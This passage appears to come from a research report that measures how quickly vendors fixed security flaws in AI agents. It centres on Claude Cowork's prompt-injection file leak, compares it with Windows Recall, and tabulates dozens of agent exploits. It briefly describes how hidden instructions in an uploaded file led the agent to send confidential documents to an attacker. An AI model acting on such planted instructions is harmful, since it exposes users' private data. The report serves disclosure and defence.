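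Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the leak in Cowork. The user had given Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a Word file that was disguised as a skill and contained invisible instructions. Cowork then sent a loan estimate with partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking for approval. This demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Opus 4.5 resists such instructions better, but it leaked customer records in a separate test.

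| Date | Event | Days since first report | Days since Cowork's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2025 | Rehberger reports the leak in Claude's chat app | 0 | −79 |
| 30 October 2025 | Anthropic accepts that such leaks are in scope | 5 | −74 |
| 12 January 2026 | Cowork launches for Max subscribers with Macs | 79 | 0 |
| 14 January | PromptArmor demonstrates the leak in Cowork | 81 | 2 |
| 16 January | Pro subscribers get access | 83 | 4 |
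| 23 January | Team and Enterprise customers get access | 90 | 11 |
| 10 February | Cowork launches on Windows | 108 | 29 |
| Mid-February | Anthropic partly fixes the leak, according to one blog | About 113 | About 34 |
| 9 April | Cowork becomes generally available | 166 | 87 |
| 25 May | Anthropic describes its fix | 212 | 133 |

Secondary accounts differ on some of these details. Breached.company, a security news site, dates both the launch and the demonstration a day later, but Willison wrote about the launch on 12 January (Willison, 2026) and linked to PromptArmor's undated page in *14th January 2026* (Willison, 2026). Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) places the original flaw in Claude Code, whereas Rehberger's post shows it in the chat app. The dates for wider access come from aimaker's *The Complete Guide to Every Claude Update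 in Q1 2026*, and the general availability date comes from Releasebot's *Claude Apps Release Notes* (2026).

### What Anthropic changed

By 16 January Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and promised to update Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cowork's could access only the folders the user had shared.

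Anthropic later explained that its fix uses a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's address and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. This is close to what Rehberger had proposed. The check had to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not tell Cowork's requests from those of other programs.

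Anthropic lists the leak under the heading "Risk we missed" and credits an unnamed third party. Anthropic had received a report of the same route, with a proposed fix, 79 days before the launch, although the engineers who designed Cowork's network rules may still have missed the risk. Anthropic has not said whether the report failed to reach the Cowork team or the team launched despite it.

The date of the fix is uncertain. Only Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a personal blog post, places it in mid-February, and it gets the year of Cowork's launch wrong. Firm evidence shows that the leak worked on 14 January and that Anthropic had published its description of the fix by 25 May, the date in RSS Parrot's *Anthropic Engineering Blog* (2026). The lag is therefore 81 to 212 days from the first report and 2 to 133 days from Cowork's launch.

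*Inside Claude Cowork*, an undated outside examination by Pluto Security, supports Anthropic's account of what changed. The researchers found a proxy that decrypted only traffic to Anthropic's address. For other approved sites, such as GitHub, the proxy checked the domain but could not read the content. Rehberger had warned that other approved domains might allow similar leaks, so the proxy may be only a first mitigation. Pluto did not demonstrate such a leak, although it was reporting several other problems to Anthropic privately.

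Anthropic's explanation also covers only Cowork and gives no date for a fix in the chat app, where Rehberger found the leak. The known lag for the chat app is therefore at least 81 days, counted to the day PromptArmor called the flaw unremediated. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that new Cowork tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers since 6 October 2026, but doesn't mention whether the proxy's check moved with them.

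### Why an inherited flaw needs two lags

For an inherited flaw, the report-to-fix lag includes time before the new product existed. If the mid-February date is right, Anthropic knew about the leak for 113 days before fixing it, but Cowork's users were exposed for only the last 34, because Cowork launched 79 days after the report.

Each figure is misleading on its own. The lag from launch makes the leak look like a new flaw that Anthropic fixed in about a month, while the lag from the report suggests that Cowork users were at risk for almost four months. If Anthropic had delayed Cowork's launch until mid-February, the lag from launch would have been zero, but the report-to-fix lag would still have been 113 days.

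### Anthropic's case for launching

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview and told users that it carried unique risks. PPC Land's *Anthropic opens Claude Code's automation power to everyone with Cowork* quotes the announcement, which described agent safety as "still an active area of development in the industry". Security Boulevard reports that Anthropic promised to improve the product rapidly and that users chose which folders and connectors Claude could access. The virtual machine kept Claude from accessing the rest of the computer, including stored passwords. Both limits reduced the harm a successful attack could do.

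The attack also depended on the user opening a malicious file. A member of a group at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote in *Introducing Cowork, a powerful new tool for your desktop* (Phys-npps-members-l, 2026) that it required "some contrivance", but advised colleagues to use Cowork only in careful experiments. PromptArmor considers the situation common because people often give an assistant files they found online. None of these accounts describes a theft from a real user.

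Anthropic's reliance on warnings is the weaker part of its case. It advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions, but office documents are often sensitive, and PromptArmor points out that Anthropic was encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops. Willison thought it unfair to ask non-programmers to recognise a prompt injection. Anthropic's engineers partly agree, as they chose a virtual machine because they thought such users couldn't be expected to judge technical commands. The published warnings were also general, so users who read them would not have learned that the network restrictions had a known hole.

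Cowork's preview status limited users' exposure only briefly. Anthropic had kept its Claude for Chrome pilot to 1,000 subscribers for its first months, but it opened Cowork to Pro subscribers two days after PromptArmor's publication. If the leak wasn't fixed until mid-February, business customers and Windows users also got access while it was open. Anthropic still tells users that they are responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including scheduled tasks that run while they are away.

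### Windows Recall before its release

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for a new class of computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to release it on 18 June as a preview, but every buyer of the new computers would have received it, turned on by default.

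Microsoft emphasised that the pictures stayed on the user's computer. By the end of May, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had found that storing them locally offered little protection against malicious software. Recall stored the extracted text in an ordinary database. Windows encrypted the disk but unlocked the files when the user logged in, so any program running under the user's account could then copy a searchable record of messages, documents and websites. In early June, another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released TotalRecall, a tool that did this automatically. Britain's data protection regulator had already asked Microsoft about the feature's safeguards.

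On 7 June Microsoft promised to switch Recall off by default, encrypt the database and require users to confirm their identity before opening it. It still planned to launch on schedule. Six days later it withdrew Recall from the launch and said that members of its Windows Insider testing programme would get it first, within weeks. Microsoft later postponed the Insider release to October and then to December.

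The redesign, which Microsoft described in September 2024, changed both the defaults and the architecture:

- Users have to turn Recall on, and they can remove it from Windows.
- Recall encrypts its data with keys that the computer's security chip protects.
- It processes the data in an enclave, an isolated area of memory that other programs can't read, even with administrator rights.
- Users have to confirm their identity through Windows Hello, Microsoft's face, fingerprint and PIN login.
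- A filter, on by default, tries to avoid saving passwords and card numbers.

Insiders received this version on 22 November 2024, 157 days after the planned launch. General release began on 25 April 2025, 154 days later, though not yet in the European Economic Area.

### What later testers found

The redesign closed the simple route that TotalRecall had used, but the filter worked poorly. In December 2024, Tom's Hardware found that the preview recognised card details on the payment pages of two online shops but still saved those entered in a text file, a loan application and a simple web form. The Register, another technology news site, found similar gaps in August 2025, after general release.

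Beaumont tested Recall again in April 2025 and judged its security much improved. He also found that someone who knew the user's PIN could open the whole history without a face or fingerprint scan, which matters when the attacker is a partner or colleague. The next month, Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows messaging app to keep conversations out of Recall.

In April 2026, Hagenah released a successor to TotalRecall. It waited for the user to log in to Recall and then took the data from a less protected program that displays it, without breaking the encryption or the enclave. Microsoft replied that this crossed no security boundary. The attack is harder than copying a database, but it again lets a program running under the user's account read the history. The delay therefore led to a safer product, but Microsoft's critics did not consider it fully repaired.

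### Delay and exposure compared

The table shows each company's response to the flaw known before launch. For Recall, the first mitigation in the table is the encrypted version of November 2024.

| | Claude Cowork | Windows Recall |
|---|---|---|
| First report or public criticism | 25 October 2025 | End of May 2024 |
| First mitigation reaches users | Mid-February 2026, or by 25 May | 22 November 2024 |
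| Report-to-fix lag | About 113 days, at most 212 | About 175 days |
| Delay to launch | None known | 157 days to the preview, 311 to general release |
| User exposure to the known flaw | About 34 days, at most 133 | None from an official release |

If the mid-February date is right, Microsoft took longer than Anthropic to fix its flaw, but its users were safer from that flaw because they did not have the product. Release policy can therefore affect users' exposure more than the speed of repair does. The drawback was that Microsoft's customers went without a feature the company had used to advertise the new computers.

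Cowork might not have needed a long delay. If the fix came in mid-February, Anthropic took about 32 days after PromptArmor's demonstration. If it had started when Rehberger reported the leak and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in late November, about seven weeks before the launch. This estimate is rough because Cowork's virtual machine may not have existed by then and the date of the fix is uncertain.

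### Why one pair cannot settle the policy

The two companies made different choices, but their products also differed in almost every other respect. Recall would have been on by default and recorded nearly everything on the screen, and fixing it required a new architecture. Cowork was an optional tool for paying subscribers, with access to selected folders, and it needed a check on one kind of network request. With only one product under each policy, nobody can separate the policy's effect from the effects of these differences.

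The severity of the flaw probably influenced the choice too. Microsoft withdrew Recall after weeks of public criticism, and companies are more likely to delay a product when its flaw looks serious. Even a large sample could therefore make delay look bad, because the delayed products would have started with the worst flaws.

The harm from exposure and the benefit lost by waiting are also in different units. If waiting for a fix removes exactly the days on which users would have been exposed, waiting is better when the expected harm to a user from one day of exposure is greater than the benefit of one day's use. There is no public estimate of either for Cowork, and the absence of known thefts doesn't show that the harm was zero. For Recall, nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been on the original version.

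A better comparison would need many launches with known flaws, including those that attracted little attention. IBM's coding agent Bob could be added. Breached.company reports that PromptArmor got Bob to run malicious software during its closed beta, so IBM could fix the flaw before general release. However, IBM said it had found no record of a direct report.

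## What the cases show when their dates are compared

For 39 of the flaws described so far, public sources show at least roughly how long the vendor took to respond to a report. Vendors fixed 28 of them, and the median time from report to fix was 44 to 75 days. The other 11 were still open when somebody last checked, and including them raises the median to 81 to 135 days.

### Launch, report, fix and notice

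Fewer of the flaws are in features with a known launch date. The table lists 18 of these and measures each lag from the feature's first release to any users, including previews. Some of the launch-to-fix lags are upper limits on how long the flaw existed, because a later update may have introduced it. For example, the leak involving ChatGPT's memory feature required the Mac app, which may have come out after the feature.

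| Flaw | Launch | Report | First mitigation | Public notice | Status | Launch-to-fix lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted products** | | | | | | |
| ChatGPT images | 23 Mar 2023 | 9 Apr 2023 | 12–21 Dec 2023 | 14 Apr 2023 | Bypassed later | 264–273 |
| ShadowLeak | Feb 2025 | 18 Jun 2025 | Early Aug 2025 | 18 Sep 2025 | Bypassed later | 154–190 |
| Copirate 365 | Sep or Oct 2025 | 16 Oct 2025 | 5 Mar 2026 | Missing | Fixed | 140–185 |
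| **Installed products** | | | | | | |
| ChatGPT memory, Mac app | Feb 2024 | Jun 2024 | Sep 2024 | 20 Sep 2024 | Partly fixed | 185–232 |
| Git server, repository creation | 25 Nov 2024 | 24 Jun 2025 | 25 Sep 2025 | 17 Dec 2025 | Fixed | 304 |
| Git server, repository limit | 25 Nov 2024 | 24 Jun 2025 | 17 or 18 Dec 2025 | 17 Dec 2025 | Fixed | 387–388 |
| Git server, unchecked options | 25 Nov 2024 | 6 Jul 2025 | 17 or 18 Dec 2025 | 17 Dec 2025 | Fixed | 387–388 |
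| Claude Code, safe commands | 24 Feb 2025 | 26 May 2025 | 6 Jun 2025 | Aug 2025 | Fixed | 102 |
| Gemini CLI | 25 Jun 2025 | Missing | 25 Jul 2025 | 28 Jul 2025 | Fixed | 30 |
| Comet, page summary | Jul 2025 | 25 Jul 2025 | 27 Jul–13 Aug 2025 | 20 Aug 2025 | Partly open | 2–43 |
| Comet, puzzle attack | Jul 2025 | 20 Oct 2025 | None by 24 Jun 2026 | By 24 Jun 2026 | Open | At least 334 |
| Kiro | 15 Jul 2025 | 15 Jul 2025 | 1–5 Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | Perhaps partly fixed | 17–21 |
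| Claude for Chrome, ShadowPrompt | 26 Aug 2025 | Missing | 15 Jan 2026 | Missing | Bypassed later | 142 |
| Claude for Chrome, puzzle attack | 26 Aug 2025 | 26 Jan 2026 | None by 24 Jun 2026 | By 24 Jun 2026 | Open | At least 302 |
| Claude Code, empty list | 20 Oct 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 26 Nov 2025 | 4 Dec 2025 | Fixed | 37 |
| Claude Code, null byte | 20 Oct 2025 | 3 Apr 2026 | 31 Mar or 1 Apr 2026 | 20 May 2026 | Fixed | 162–163 |
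| ChatGPT Atlas, puzzle attack | 21 Oct 2025 | 30 Oct 2025 | By 24 Jun 2026 | By 24 Jun 2026 | Fixed | 9–246 |
| Claude Cowork | 12 Jan 2026 | 25 Oct 2025 | Mid-Feb, or by 25 May 2026 | 14 Jan 2026 | Perhaps partly fixed | 2–133 |

The next table gives the median of each lag as a range, because many dates are uncertain. The range runs from the median with every lag at its shortest possible length to the median with every lag at its longest.

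| Lag | Cases | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-to-fix | 16 fixed flaws | 141 to 174 days | 2 to 388 days |
| Report-to-fix | 28 fixed flaws | 44 to 75 days | At most 3 days to about 10 months |
| Notice | 13 fixed flaws | 3 to 19 days | −251 to 83 days |
| Adoption | None | Unknown | Unknown |

The median time to public notice is short mostly because of researchers. In nine of the 13 cases, someone outside the company told the public first.

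No vendor has published figures on how quickly users installed these fixes. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from a study of five products that isolate code written by AI. The developers of the underlying isolation software generally had patches ready on the day a flaw became public. The products built on that software were up to date in some cases and at least 471 days behind in others.

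The comparison excludes Windows Recall because it is not an agent. It also excludes ClawHub's lack of screening and the way MCP starts local servers, because these are policy or design choices. SearchLeak, ReLeak and the thirty-odd Claude Code fixes that Backslash counted have no public report dates, so the report-to-fix figures exclude them.

### Hosted products were slower

The following table sorts the 39 flaws by report-to-fix lag, in days.

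| Time of first mitigation | Hosted products | Installed products |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | Claude images (14) | OpenClaw link (3), Claude Code empty list (5–8), Claude Code safe commands (11), Amazon Q (12–13), Comet page summary (2–19), Kiro (17–21), Cursor diagrams (29), Gemini CLI (at most 30) |
| Within 90 days | ShadowLeak (44–53), Bing Chat images (23–68), ZombieAgent (81) | Amp (at most 35), GitHub Copilot settings (44), Claude Code Security Review (1–60) |
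| Before or after day 90 | EchoLeak (60–150) | ChatGPT memory (63–111), Claude Cowork (81–212), Atlas puzzle (at most 237) |
| After 90 days | Reprompt (135), Copirate 365 (140), Copilot hidden characters (120–167), ChatGPT images (247–256), CoSnitch (230–260), ChatGPT cloud storage bypass (about 300) | Git server (93, 164–165 and 176–177) |
| Open when last checked | GitHub Copilot Agent (46 or more), OpenAI API logs (66), Claude file upload (81), ChatGPT Bing bypass (84), Devin (122), Gemini hidden text (about 640) | Claude for Chrome forged click (54 or more), Windsurf (77 and 91), Claude for Chrome puzzle (149), Comet puzzle (247) |

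Hosted products took much longer to fix than installed ones in this sample, even though their vendors do not have to prepare a release for users to install. The median time to fix was 120 to 140 days for the 11 fixed flaws in hosted products and 12 to 35 days for the 17 in installed ones.

Hosting itself is probably not the cause. Microsoft and OpenAI made ten of the 11 hosted fixes, so the figure mostly reflects those two companies. The flaws in their products were also harder to fix without removing useful features than the skipped approval steps in many of the installed coding agents. The other hosted fix, Anthropic's "Show Image" button, took two weeks.

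### Old channels, partial fixes and late notices

In at least 14 of the 39 flaws, the product leaked data by automatically opening a web address or loading an image or font. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all received reports of this kind of leak by July 2023. Embrace The Red calls it one of the most common security flaws in AI applications, and lists Google's Gemini and GitHub Copilot among the other products that needed a fix. New features kept reintroducing it, such as deep research in ChatGPT and HTML previews in Copilot. The main exceptions to this pattern are the flaws that let coding agents edit their own permissions, which arose only when vendors gave agents files to edit and commands to run.

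First fixes often failed. Researchers later got around at least five of them: ChatGPT's image check, the ShadowLeak repair, Comet's first patches, Cursor's change to diagrams and the ShadowPrompt repair in Claude for Chrome. Fame Systems, a secondary source, reports that Microsoft also quietly made a partial fix for CoSnitch in February 2026. If so, the lag to first mitigation would fall from at least 230 days to at most 89. Varonis, which found the flaw, mentions only the August patches, so the table keeps the longer figure. Using the shorter one would reduce the lower bound of the overall median from 44 to 38 days and leave the upper bound unchanged.

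Users of hosted products often learned about a fix weeks after it was made. The delay was 23 days for ZombieAgent, about six weeks for ShadowLeak and 18 to 77 days for the three ReLeak routes. For CoSnitch, however, Microsoft published an advisory on the day of the patch, even though customers had nothing to do, as Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* states. Users of installed products were not reliably told sooner. Cursor and Gemini CLI users had notice within three days, but Claude Code users waited seven weeks for notice of the null-byte flaw, and users of Anthropic's Git server waited 83 days for notice of the first of its three flaws.

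A fast response can also follow a long exposure. Anthropic received the report of Claude Code's safe-command flaw 91 days after launch and fixed it 11 days later, for a total of 102 days. By contrast, OpenAI received a report of ChatGPT's image leak 17 days after it launched plugins, so almost all of the exposure came after the company knew.

### How to count flaws that are still open

The 11 flaws that are still open are censored cases, meaning that only their minimum lag is known. Leaving them out makes repairs look faster than they are, and so does treating each minimum as the full lag. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes each open case up to the date it was last observed.

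The estimate gives S(t), the share of flaws still unfixed *t* days after the report:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

The product has one factor for each day up to *t* on which at least one flaw was fixed. In each factor, *n* is the number of flaws still open and under observation just before that day, and *d* is the number fixed that day.

If we take every uncertain lag at its shortest, vendors had fixed 15 of the 39 flaws by day 44, so the share still open, S(44), was 24/39, or 62%. Nobody documented the status of two of the open flaws after days 46 and 54, respectively, so they leave the calculation on those days without counting as fixed or as permanently open. On day 60, a vendor fixed one of the remaining 22, which multiplies the estimated share still open by 1 − 1/22 and lowers it to 59%.

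Continuing in this way gives an S(90) of 50% with the shortest lags and 60% with the longest. Among the 28 fixed flaws alone, 32% to 46% took longer than 90 days. The median lag, the day S(t) falls to half, is 81 to 135 days, compared with 44 to 75 for the fixed flaws. Even if the 39 flaws were a random sample, the 95% margin of error on S(90) would be about ±16 percentage points.

The method assumes that flaws which drop out are as likely to be fixed later as those still being observed, which is doubtful here. Researchers often publish because a vendor has refused to act or stopped answering, and such flaws are less likely to be fixed soon. But publication also puts pressure on the vendor, and few researchers test again afterwards, so some of the 11 flaws may have been fixed within days without anyone recording it. The first problem makes the estimated lags too short, and the second makes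 them too long.

### A corrected average for MCP servers

The study of MCP servers by Shi and colleagues needs the same correction, because its average of 37.3 days covers only the 41 repaired flaws. The other 12 were still open after an average of 92.3 days. The paper gives averages instead of individual dates, so a Kaplan–Meier estimate is impossible. A simpler model assumes that every open flaw has the same chance of being repaired on any given day.

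Together, the 53 flaws were open for 41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3 ≈ 2,637 days. Maintainers made 41 repairs in that time, which is a rate of about 1.6% per flaw per day. The average wait is the inverse of this rate:

(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 41 ≈ 64 days

The corrected average is 72% longer than the 37-day average that leaves out unrepaired flaws. With only 41 repairs, the corrected average has a 95% confidence interval of about 47 to 87 days.

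Even 64 days may be too low an average. Excluding the four repairs that did not stop the attack reduces the divisor to 37 and raises the average to at least 71 days. The model also assumes a constant repair rate. If some of the maintainers with open flaws never act, the chance of repair falls as a flaw gets older, and the true average is longer than any figure this model can produce.

The 64 days is a mean, so it is not directly comparable with the median of 81 to 135 days for the 39 flaws. Under the constant-rate model, a mean of 64 days corresponds to a median of about 45, because a few long waits raise the mean. Shi and colleagues also count from the first public report instead of the private one.

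### When the reported attack stops but the flaw remains

All of these lags end with the first mitigation, which can be incomplete. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, could load code from a local file and run it as a tool without the operator's permission. After a report, its developers added a permission check in two places where this happened but missed a third, which later received its own CVE as a "patch bypass".

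Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, tested the reported route and the missed one on three versions.

| PraisonAI version | Reported route | Missed route |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Open | Open |
| 4.6.31 | Blocked | Open |
| 4.6.32 | Blocked | Blocked |

Someone who repeated only the original attack on version 4.6.31 would have recorded the flaw as fixed. The public record lists 4.5.139 as the version with the first fix, but Garware found that the check first appears in 4.5.140. The flaw therefore has three possible fix versions, and only the last closed both routes. Garware gives no calendar dates, so the number of days between them is unknown.

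Each of Garware's tests includes a control that confirms the route still loads code when the operator has allowed it. If the control fails, the result is inconclusive, because a broken test would otherwise look the same as a successful fix. Researchers who retest hosted agents could use such controls too, since an attack may fail when the product is unavailable or its interface has changed.

The tests called PraisonAI's loading functions directly and did not carry out a full attack from outside. Garware also chose the cases by hand, so they cannot show how common incomplete fixes are. Other studies give rough figures. Four of the 41 MCP repairs failed (10%), and in an older study about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. In this sample, fixes are known to have failed for five of the 30 fixed flaws (17%), counting two without a usable report-to-fix lag. That share is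 a minimum because nobody has published a retest of most of the others.

The error can be large. For ChatGPT's image leak it was about nine months, because the first mitigation did not cover the iPhone app.

### Why the sample is not representative

Researchers choose products that are famous or that they use themselves. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI account for 27 of the 39 flaws. Rehberger was the first to report 17 of them, so the sample partly reflects one person's interests and methods. Agents that nobody has examined are missing from the sample, and they may well have worse security.

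Vendors also differ in how much they disclose. An open-source project that publishes an advisory for every flaw can look worse than a company that fixes flaws silently. OpenClaw has only one flaw in the table of report-to-fix lags, but *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found 629 OpenClaw advisories among the 35,774 that GitHub had reviewed by September 2026, more than for any other project. Part of the reason is that OpenClaw's developers and the people who find its flaws document so much, so the advisory count alone doesn't show that it is the most dangerous software on GitHub.

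The timing of publication creates another bias. Fortune (2025) reports that Aim held back its EchoLeak research until Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw. Rehberger likewise waited for Microsoft's approval before publishing the hidden-character leak. Project Zero publishes at its deadline even if there is no fix. If finders always wait for a fix, every published flaw has been fixed, and the vendor appears to fix everything. This may be why none of the 11 open flaws is in Microsoft 365 Copilot or Copilot Personal.

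Waiting also hides slow repairs that are still under way. A survey of public cases on 17 August 2026 would have missed CoSnitch, which Microsoft had known about for about eight months. The Kaplan–Meier estimate cannot correct for this, because it can include unfixed flaws only if they are public. As with the Copilot flaws, an apparent improvement in recent months may therefore not be real.

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, measured how long new software goes before anyone reports a flaw in it, which is often a large part of the launch-to-fix lag. They studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems and browsers. In 62% of the releases, the wait for the first publicly reported flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second, even though the easy flaws are still there just after a release. The first wait, which they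 call the "honeymoon", had a median length of 110 days, and its median ratio to the second wait was 1.54.

"Familiarity Breeds Contempt" concludes that the honeymoon depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with a program, and less on its quality. Releases that reused old code had shorter honeymoons because attackers already knew that code.

Several agents had almost no honeymoon. Public reports of successful attacks came two days after the launches of ChatGPT Atlas and Claude Cowork, 33 days after Gemini CLI's and at most 50 days after Comet's. A plausible reason is that attackers already knew what to try, since prompt injection works in much the same way on every agent, and Cowork inherited a leak that Rehberger had already found. Anthropic's Git server, which fewer people attacked, went 387 days before its first flaws became public. But these products are in the sample because somebody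 found a flaw in them, so they can't show how long the typical agent's honeymoon lasts.

### Repair times in ordinary software

Project Zero has published the most detailed figures on how quickly large vendors fix ordinary software. According to Schoen (2022), the team reported 376 flaws to vendors between 2019 and 2021 under its 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 351 of them (93%), in an average of 61 days. The average fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021.

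The Zero Day Initiative's cases take longer. *SoK*, a November 2026 review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, sampled 1,417 of the initiative's advisories. For the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

| Sample of fixed flaws | Deadline | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, 2023–2026 | Varies | 74 to 105 days | 44 to 75 days |
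| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 90 days | 61 days | Missing |
| Zero Day Initiative, 2016–2026 | 120 days | Missing | 96 to 119 days, depending on the year |

Fixes for agents appear slower than those in Project Zero's cases but faster than those in the Zero Day Initiative's. The two programmes cover different software, but the figures suggest that vendors work partly to the deadline they are given. Schoen also warns that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than most because they trust the reports and know that the team will publish. Most people who report flaws in agents have less influence over vendors.

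Vendors fixed a smaller share of the flaws in agents than of those in Project Zero's sample. Of the agent flaws, 28% were open when last checked, while vendors left about 7% of the flaws in Project Zero's sample unfixed. Part of that difference comes from researchers who publicise a flaw because the vendor has not fixed it. Of the flaws that vendors did fix, 84% in Project Zero's sample met the 90-day deadline, compared with 54% to 68% in agents.

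Microsoft appears in both samples, so comparing its results removes some of the differences between vendors. It took an average of 83 days to fix each of 80 flaws Project Zero reported. Four of the five known lags for Copilot were at least 120 days. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly update cycle lengthened its repair times for ordinary software. That explanation hardly applies to Copilot, because Microsoft can change most of it on its own servers at any time.

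The browser data in Schoen's analysis help explain why fixes for installed agents lag. Chrome's developers took an average of 5 days to write a public patch and another 25 to release it to users. Cursor's image fix followed nearly the same pattern, taking 7 days to write and 22 to release. For products like these, releasing security fixes separately would save more time than writing them faster.

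### Whether AI has changed repair times

AI systems now find many flaws in ordinary software, so repair times from earlier years might no longer be a fair comparison. Lbath and colleagues tested this with a decade of public records. They counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Yet the time from report to fix had not changed noticeably. The latest quarter had the highest median in the Zero Day Initiative series, at 148 days, but the data for that quarter covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

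Google's Chrome team was, if anything, a little faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders in 2026 than it was from 2020 to 2023. Its median time fell from 50 days to between 36 and 45. For reports that credited an AI system with finding the flaw, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer or about simpler flaws, so the difference does not show that AI sped up the repairs.

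AI tools also help write fixes, but there is little sign so far that this speeds up the later steps. Segal and colleagues found 469 GitHub advisories linked to traces of coding agents, mostly in the fixes. GitHub took an average of 22 days after publication to review these advisories, a step it completes before sending automatic alerts to affected projects. Other advisories from the same months took 19 days, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier advisories had taken 35 days, but more than half of the improvement since then came from a change in how advisories reached GitHub.

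The finding that repair times are unchanged has the same weakness as the uncorrected MCP average, because the medians cover only flaws that vendors fixed. Lbath and colleagues' own figures show that many flaws can remain unfixed. By November 2026, outside maintainers had fixed 165 of 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had sent them directly (5%), and 464 of 1,871 that a security firm had reviewed first (25%). Maintainers had fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws reported by programmes that sent them a smaller, curated set. Many of Anthropic's reports were probably recent, and the programmes differ in the software they examine and the quality of their reports. Still, the median for completed repairs could stay at 100 days for years while the number of unrepaired flaws grows.

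## Can safety debt be quantified?

Each lag describes only one flaw, so a company needs a total to know how much safety work it has put off across a whole product. Researchers have proposed treating that total as a debt. A company can estimate parts of this debt, though often only to within a factor of about 20. It can't yet calculate a single reliable figure, because the size of a safety gap depends on how capable the attackers are, and nobody knows how to close some of the gaps.

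### From technical debt to safety debt

The debt metaphor comes from Cunningham's (1992) report on financial software, *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, in which he compared shipping a first version of code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite. Otherwise, the time they spend on the flawed code counts as interest, which can eventually bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Programmers came to call this technical debt. By July 2012, the software industry group SAFECode was using "security debt" to rank tasks in its *Practical Security Stories and Security Tasks for Agile Development Environments*.

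Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, applied the idea of technical debt to systems that learn from data, which can acquire debt without anyone changing the code. For example, a threshold that engineers set by hand for marking email as spam may become wrong when the model updates on new data. They concluded that technical debt is a useful metaphor but gives no strict metric to track over time. They also warned that a team's speed is not evidence of low debt, because moving quickly often creates debt whose full effects appear later. By this reasoning, we can infer little about Claude Code's debt from its five releases a week.

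*Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, 2018) defines "safety debt" as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that let a team release working software before it meets its safety requirements. The paper describes software for controlling drones in emergencies, which was supposed to fly up to 50 drones at once and keep them at least three metres apart. Reliable collision avoidance took longer to build than the flight controls, so the team added a temporary rule that flight routes must not overlap. This let field tests continue while the unfinished requirement stayed on a list that the team reviewed after each round of development.

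This kind of debt is easy to count because somebody has written down each obligation and chosen to postpone it. But many flaws in agents arise without anyone choosing them. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) defines safety debt more broadly, as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one it needs. A gap can therefore open when a model becomes more capable and an old safeguard no longer suits it.

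They give four reasons why safety debt is harder to manage than technical debt. Capabilities and uses shift unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, most of the harm falls on third parties, and attackers or the AI systems themselves may exploit the gap. An assistant that leaks data harms its users, for example, while badly organised code mostly harms the company that wrote it.

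*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, a broader review by Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), sorts the findings of 60 studies into 31 types of debt and links them to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. The list helps engineers find debt, but it provides no common unit for adding up different types, such as poor documentation and biased data.

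### Debt cards and the containment test

Wallich and Douglas divide safety debt into principal, interest and exposure. For the Claude Cowork file leak, the principal would be the work of building a check on uploads to Anthropic's address. The interest would include the work of repeating that repair in every new product that reuses the same network rules. The exposure would be the harm users could suffer until the repair.

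They propose that companies keep a register of "debt cards". Each card links a safety claim to the evidence for it and to the organisation's decisions. A card for Cowork could have stated the claim that code in the sandbox cannot send files to a stranger, cited Rehberger's report as evidence against it, and recorded who decided to launch anyway or to wait. The card would have helped only if somebody had noticed that a flaw in the chat app also affected Cowork.

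The paper includes a containment test, which is whether the organisation could stop a failure before it does serious harm. The answer is yes only if:

time to harm > time to detect + time to mitigate

Wallich and Douglas fill in one card for a chatbot, where the answer is yes, and one for an agent, where it is no. Hypothetical times show how this can happen even if the company responds equally fast in both cases.

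| | Chatbot without tools | Agent with access to email |
|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 72 hours, because a person has to act on the bad advice | 10 seconds |
| Time to detect | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Time to mitigate | 12 hours | 12 hours |
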